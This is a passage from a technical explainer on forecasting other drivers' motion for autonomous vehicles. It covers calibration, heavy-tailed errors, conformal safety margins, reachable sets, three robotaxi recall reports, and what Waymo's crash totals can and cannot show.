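The neural driver models crashed in 45% to 63% of simulations and the rule-based ones almost never did, yet policies trained among the neural drivers were sometimes better. Jiang and colleagues suspect that policies learn to cope by training in difficult traffic. Difficulty alone was not enough, since policies trained among the random drivers did poorly. The study's overall score averages results from all eight kinds of traffic, five of which have drivers that crash often, so it favours policies trained among crash-prone drivers. But that bias cannot explain why the policy trained among IDM drivers did worse in IDM traffic than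 five of the others, including all three trained among neural drivers.

### What could reconcile the results

In Waymo's scaling study, by contrast, closed-loop failures fell along with forecasting loss. Its models differed only in scale, while Dauner and colleagues compared planners that received different information. Changing a planner's inputs can move the two scores in opposite directions. Dauner and colleagues took a version of PDM-Open that had no centreline and added the vehicle's past two seconds of motion to its inputs. Its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38. The network may have learned to repeat its last action, as policies trained by imitation can. Among models of the same design, a lower loss is more likely to mean that the model has learned more about traffic.

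Results also depend on which scenes are tested. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that lane following with collision checks nearly solves nuPlan's most widely used test, so a better forecast can improve the score only slightly. They selected 1,000 Waymo scenes with dense traffic, merges and unprotected turns, and compared them with 1,000 drawn at random. The scores below, out of 100, are for traffic that follows the IDM.

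| Planner | Random scenes | Interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 63.9 | 24.1 |
| SMART, the token model, used as a planner | 48.1 | 28.1 |
| Policy trained by self-play | 58.1 | 45.1 |
| PDM-Closed with the self-play policy as a fallback | 69.1 | 57.1 |

PDM-Closed beat both learned planners on random scenes but lost to both on interactive ones. Some of that loss is unrelated to forecasting. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, the interactive set favours scenes that require a lane change or a turn, and a planner that misses its goal scores zero. The choice of simulated drivers also had a large effect on the scores. When Distelzweig and colleagues replaced the IDM cars in the interactive scenes with a self-play policy set to drive cautiously, PDM-Closed fell from 24.1 to 8.4 and the combined planner from 57.1 to 39.1.

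## Overconfident forecasts, rare behaviour and crashes

In the merge example, the planner's choice depended on an 80% probability that the driver behind would yield. If only 60% of such drivers yield, the chance of a crash after the driver slows is 7% instead of 3%. Merging then has an average penalty of 69 points, more than the 50 for waiting, but a planner that still uses 80% will merge.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Engineers check this by grouping forecasts by their stated probability and counting how many in each group came true. In the invented example below, a forecaster has made 100 forecasts at each of four probabilities.

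| Probability given | Forecasts | Came true | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| 99% | 100 | 93 | 93% |

Of the 100 forecasts given a probability of 90%, 78 came true, so 22 were wrong instead of the expected 10. The gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency averages 6.5 percentage points over the four rows. That average understates the problem in the last row, where the gap is 6 points but failures occur at seven times the rate the planner uses.

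Kılınç and colleagues divide the remedies into three families: adjusting the outputs after training, changing the training itself, and estimating uncertainty so that engineers know where to distrust the model. The first takes the least computation because it leaves the network unchanged. A common version, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no forecast, this divides the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 have a logarithm of 2.20, and dividing by 1.74 gives 1.26, which corresponds to a probability of 78%. The same constant corrects every row here because the example's errors are unusually regular.

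The review *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that calibration has been studied far less in motion forecasting than other aspects of uncertainty.

A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. If 2% of moments come just before a lane change, a model that always predicts a 2% chance of one is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning. High probabilities are also hard to check. If a model assigns a probability of 99.9% to each of 100 events and all of them happen, the true rate could still be 97%, because at that rate all 100 would happen about 5% of the time.

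### Rare behaviour barely moves the average

Suppose one driver in 1,000 swerves into the autonomous vehicle's path. One forecaster is off by 5 m on average when a driver swerves and by 1.00 m otherwise, so its ADE is 1.004 m. A second is off by 1.01 m whether or not the driver swerves. Ranking by ADE puts the first forecaster ahead, even though a vehicle using it and passing 1,000 drivers a day would encounter about one swerve a day, with an average forecast error of 5 m. RMSE favours the second by only 2 mm.

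The recordings may also contain too few dangerous moments. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared that dataset with separate recordings from commercial robotaxi operations in Phoenix and found significant differences in how vehicles set off at intersections, slowed to a stop and changed lanes. The Waymo dataset under-represented sharp braking and short gaps between vehicles. The two sets of recordings differ in place, period and sensors, so the comparison cannot show what caused the differences. But a model trained and scored on the Waymo dataset is penalised little for forecasting hard braking badly.

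### Heavier tails than a bell curve

Many of the networks in earlier sections output a bell curve, which assigns almost no probability to very large errors. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on recordings of autonomous vehicles and of human drivers in Germany, the United States and China. They trained LSTMs to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead from 2.4 seconds of history. Then they divided each error by the predicted standard deviation.

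The chance that a scaled miss exceeds a size σ closely followed a formula they call a shifted power law:

P(miss larger than σ) = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

Here *a* sets the scale and *k*, which is negative, sets how slowly the probability falls as misses get larger. The "shift" is the 1 inside the brackets, which makes the probability 1 at σ = 0. With *a* fixed at 5, the average *k* for human drivers was −0.21. The table compares the power law at those values with a standard bell curve and with one widened 2.2 times to match the power law's overall spread.

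| Miss larger than | Standard bell curve | Shifted power law | Widened bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 predicted standard deviations | 1 in 22 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 27 | 1 in 44 |
| 10 | 1 in 6.6 × 10²² | 1 in 190 | 1 in 190,000 |

In the recordings, forecast errors beyond five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve predicts. The power law came within about 12% of the true frequency on average, while the Laplace and Student's t distributions, which are also heavy-tailed, were off by roughly a factor of ten.

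Much of that factor of 71,000 comes from the width of the bell curve. At five predictions a second, one miss in 27 means one every five or six seconds for each driver, which is too often for most of them to be emergencies. The LSTMs' predicted standard deviations were evidently too small, and a bell curve of the right width does almost as well as the power law at five standard deviations. The curve's shape matters further out, and at ten standard deviations even the widened bell curve underestimates the frequency of misses by a factor of about 1,000.

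For forecasting models that output bell curves, this suggests two separate repairs, first checking the curve's width against held-out data and then replacing the curve with one whose tail falls more slowly. A mixture of bell curves can imitate a heavy tail by giving a small weight to one wide curve, but far enough out that curve also falls too fast.

Chen, Huang and colleagues also simulated traffic with each kind of randomness. With bell curves, the simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, a distance over which real drivers would have about 70. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of about 2. The test statistic for that comparison implies only about four simulated crashes, so the simulator's long-run rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 8 per million miles.

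These results are for forecasts 0.2 seconds ahead. Checks at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds gave similar distributions, but a planner needs forecasts of several seconds. If the errors at successive steps were independent, the distribution of their sum over five seconds would be closer to a bell curve. But a driver who brakes hard for two seconds produces a run of errors in the same direction, so the heavy tail may well remain. The study did not test this.

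### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction leaves the shape of the errors open. It sets a margin around each forecast from the errors the forecaster has made before:

1. Choose the share of outcomes that should fall inside the margin, such as 90%.
2. Collect 99 recorded cases that the forecaster did not train on, and measure its error in each at the chosen horizon.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest.
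4. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast.

If the new case comes from the same kind of traffic as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So 90% of the time, the error ranks in the first 90 places and the car is inside the circle. The 90% rate holds for any forecaster, but a poor one gets a large circle.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows how large a safety margin around a forecast may need to be. It used the constant-velocity baseline to forecast 49,787 vehicle paths from nuScenes over six seconds, with a median final error of 9.4 m. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers set the margin from 1,000 random cases and tested it on the rest. The margin was a circle around the forecast with a radius of 24 m, and it covered 90.1% of cases on average.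 That circle is about 13 lanes across, and a planner that had to avoid all of it could hardly drive in traffic.

The 90% is also an average over random draws of the cases used to set the margin. The circle covered at least 90% of the remaining cases in only 55% of draws. Stricter versions of the method, which take a slightly higher place in the ranking, did so in 89% to 100% of draws, with radii of 24.8 to 26.8 m.

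A margin set for a single moment does not give the same protection over a whole path. A forecast every half-second for six seconds covers 12 moments, and the car can leave its circle at any of them. A simple way to keep the entire path inside with 90% probability is to enlarge each circle until it has a 99.2% chance of containing the car.

The same calculation can stretch the uncertainty region a network predicts instead of drawing a plain circle. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) did this for two versions of a highway forecaster and brought the share of outcomes inside the region close to the 95% target. In one example scene, the regions were small at short horizons and grew steadily up to five seconds.

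### When the traffic changes

The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the ones used to set the margin. In the nuScenes test, 90% of errors were below 23.9 m in Boston and 23.7 m in Singapore, so a change of city made little difference. But margins set on cars driving straight, with a radius of about 20 m, covered only 67% of turning cars.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) set margins for its own forecaster on nuScenes vehicles moving below 5 m/s and tested them on faster ones. Coverage rose to 99.8%, because fast vehicles tend to hold a straight course. The target was 90%, so the margins were far wider than necessary, although the paper presents the result as evidence that the method is robust. The turning cars show that a mismatch between the vehicles used to set the margins and those used to test them can also make the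 margins dangerously narrow.

Separate margins for turning cars would solve the problem only if the planner knew which cars were about to turn. Engineers can instead widen every margin by an allowance for change. An allowance of 8 m increased the radius to 31 m, which covered 92% of the turning cars. Engineers have to choose the allowance in advance, and every method in the comparison needed one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) likewise assumes a limit on how far the distribution of errors can move, and sets margins that hold simultaneously for all road users and moments.

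The planner can also cause the change, through the dynamics gap that Tran and colleagues described. For example, a vehicle that starts to use wide margins leaves longer gaps, and other drivers move into them. The method in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) alternates between driving with the current margins and recalculating them from the resulting traffic, until the margins stabilise.

Even a valid 90% margin does not indicate how large the errors are in the remaining 10% of cases. If one driver in 1,000 swerves, the 90% guarantee can hold even when every swerve falls outside the margin. Calculating a margin that covers 99.9% of cases requires at least 999 past forecast errors, all from traffic like that being forecast.

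### Checking everything a car could do

A reachable set contains every position a vehicle could occupy at a given moment, given limits on how hard it can accelerate, brake and turn. Calculating it requires no forecast of what the driver intends. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². After one second it will be between 10 and 15.5 m ahead of where it is now, after two between 12 and 34 m, and after three between 12 and 55.5 m.

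The sets grow too fast to serve as the main forecast, but they can support a fallback. In each planning cycle, the vehicle takes the next short step along its preferred path only if it could then brake to a stop without entering any position that another vehicle could reach by that time. Otherwise, it carries out the stop it found in the previous cycle.

A strict version of this check would make ordinary driving impossible. Two cars 1.8 m wide, centred in neighbouring lanes 3.7 m wide, are 1.9 m apart. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², one could touch the other in just under a second, so the vehicle could never drive alongside anyone. Engineers therefore add assumptions, such as that a car in the next lane will stay there, which make the check depend again on how drivers behave. The check also depends on correct limits on how vehicles can move. A set calculated for a vehicle that moves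 only in the direction its wheels point would leave out places where a towed vehicle can go.

### Three recalls

In three safety defect reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), robotaxi companies traced crashes to wrong forecasts of how other vehicles would move.

The first crash happened in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), an articulated city bus pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car's sensors had detected both halves of the bus, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed. Although the rear section was still in view, the software kept basing its forecast on the expected motion of the hidden front section, assuming that it was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The car braked too late and hit the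 back of the bus. A software release of 12 January had introduced the fault. Cruise updated all its vehicles on 25 March and concluded that the same situation would not cause another collision. The recall covered 300 driving systems.

In the second case, on 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up from behind touched the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured no one.

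Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the crashes to a wrong prediction of the towed pickup's motion, and says the pickup was persistently angled and not tracking behind the truck. The report leaves the cause field blank, but that description suggests the software predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the truck. Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. Two human drivers would probably not have made the same mistake minutes apart. Cars that run the same software share its errors, so one unusual vehicle can cause several crashes before anyone corrects the error.

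The third crash, in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, is the clearest case of overconfidence. A car was edging out of a driveway towards the lane of an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the robotaxi's software forecast that the car would continue into the lane, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The other driver stopped to let it pass and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the car. No one was injured.

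Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that can occur above 40 mph. The software wrongly predicted that a car creeping forward would keep going. Zoox paused driverless operation, confirmed through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and resumed first in areas with lower speed limits. It updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April. The report does not describe how the new software forecasts such cars.

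Speed probably matters because a slower vehicle may still be able to stop after the other driver's choice becomes clear. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle needs 32 m to stop from 40 mph but 20 m from 30 mph.

One wrong forecast cannot prove that a forecaster is overconfident, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts should fail one time in ten. Showing overconfidence requires many similar cases with their stated probabilities, and none of the three reports includes any.

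### What crash totals can and cannot measure

Such crashes are rare for the distance that robotaxis drive. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article, reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

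Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, those rates give about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. The human rate covers the same cities but excludes freeways, weights areas by how much Waymo drives in them, and includes an estimate of crashes never reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives independent support for a large reduction. It compared crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate over about 50 million driverless miles.

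Good forecasting may contribute to these reductions, but the totals cannot show how much. The breakdown of Waymo's injury crashes by type illustrates why.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

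Driving through intersections requires good forecasts of other drivers, and crashes there fell by 96%. But single-vehicle crashes, which can be avoided without such forecasts, fell by 97%. Attention, moderate speed and sobriety could account for much of both reductions. A cautious planner can also avoid crashes despite poor forecasts by keeping its distance.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. The totals count every crash regardless of fault, and *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS findings, concludes that driverless vehicles seldom struck the other vehicle or contributed most to the crash. Better forecasts can do little to stop other drivers from hitting a car from behind, but a false forecast might cause such a crash if it makes the car brake for a danger that never appears. Shepardson notes that NHTSA investigated Zoox after two motorcyclists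 were injured when they hit vehicles that had braked unexpectedly.

Other failures do not appear in crash totals. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the totals mix the records of many systems. The most serious crashes are too rare to show whether one version is safer than the next. Waymo's rate is about three crashes with serious injuries per 271 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would average 0.2 such crashes over the next ten million miles instead of 0.1.
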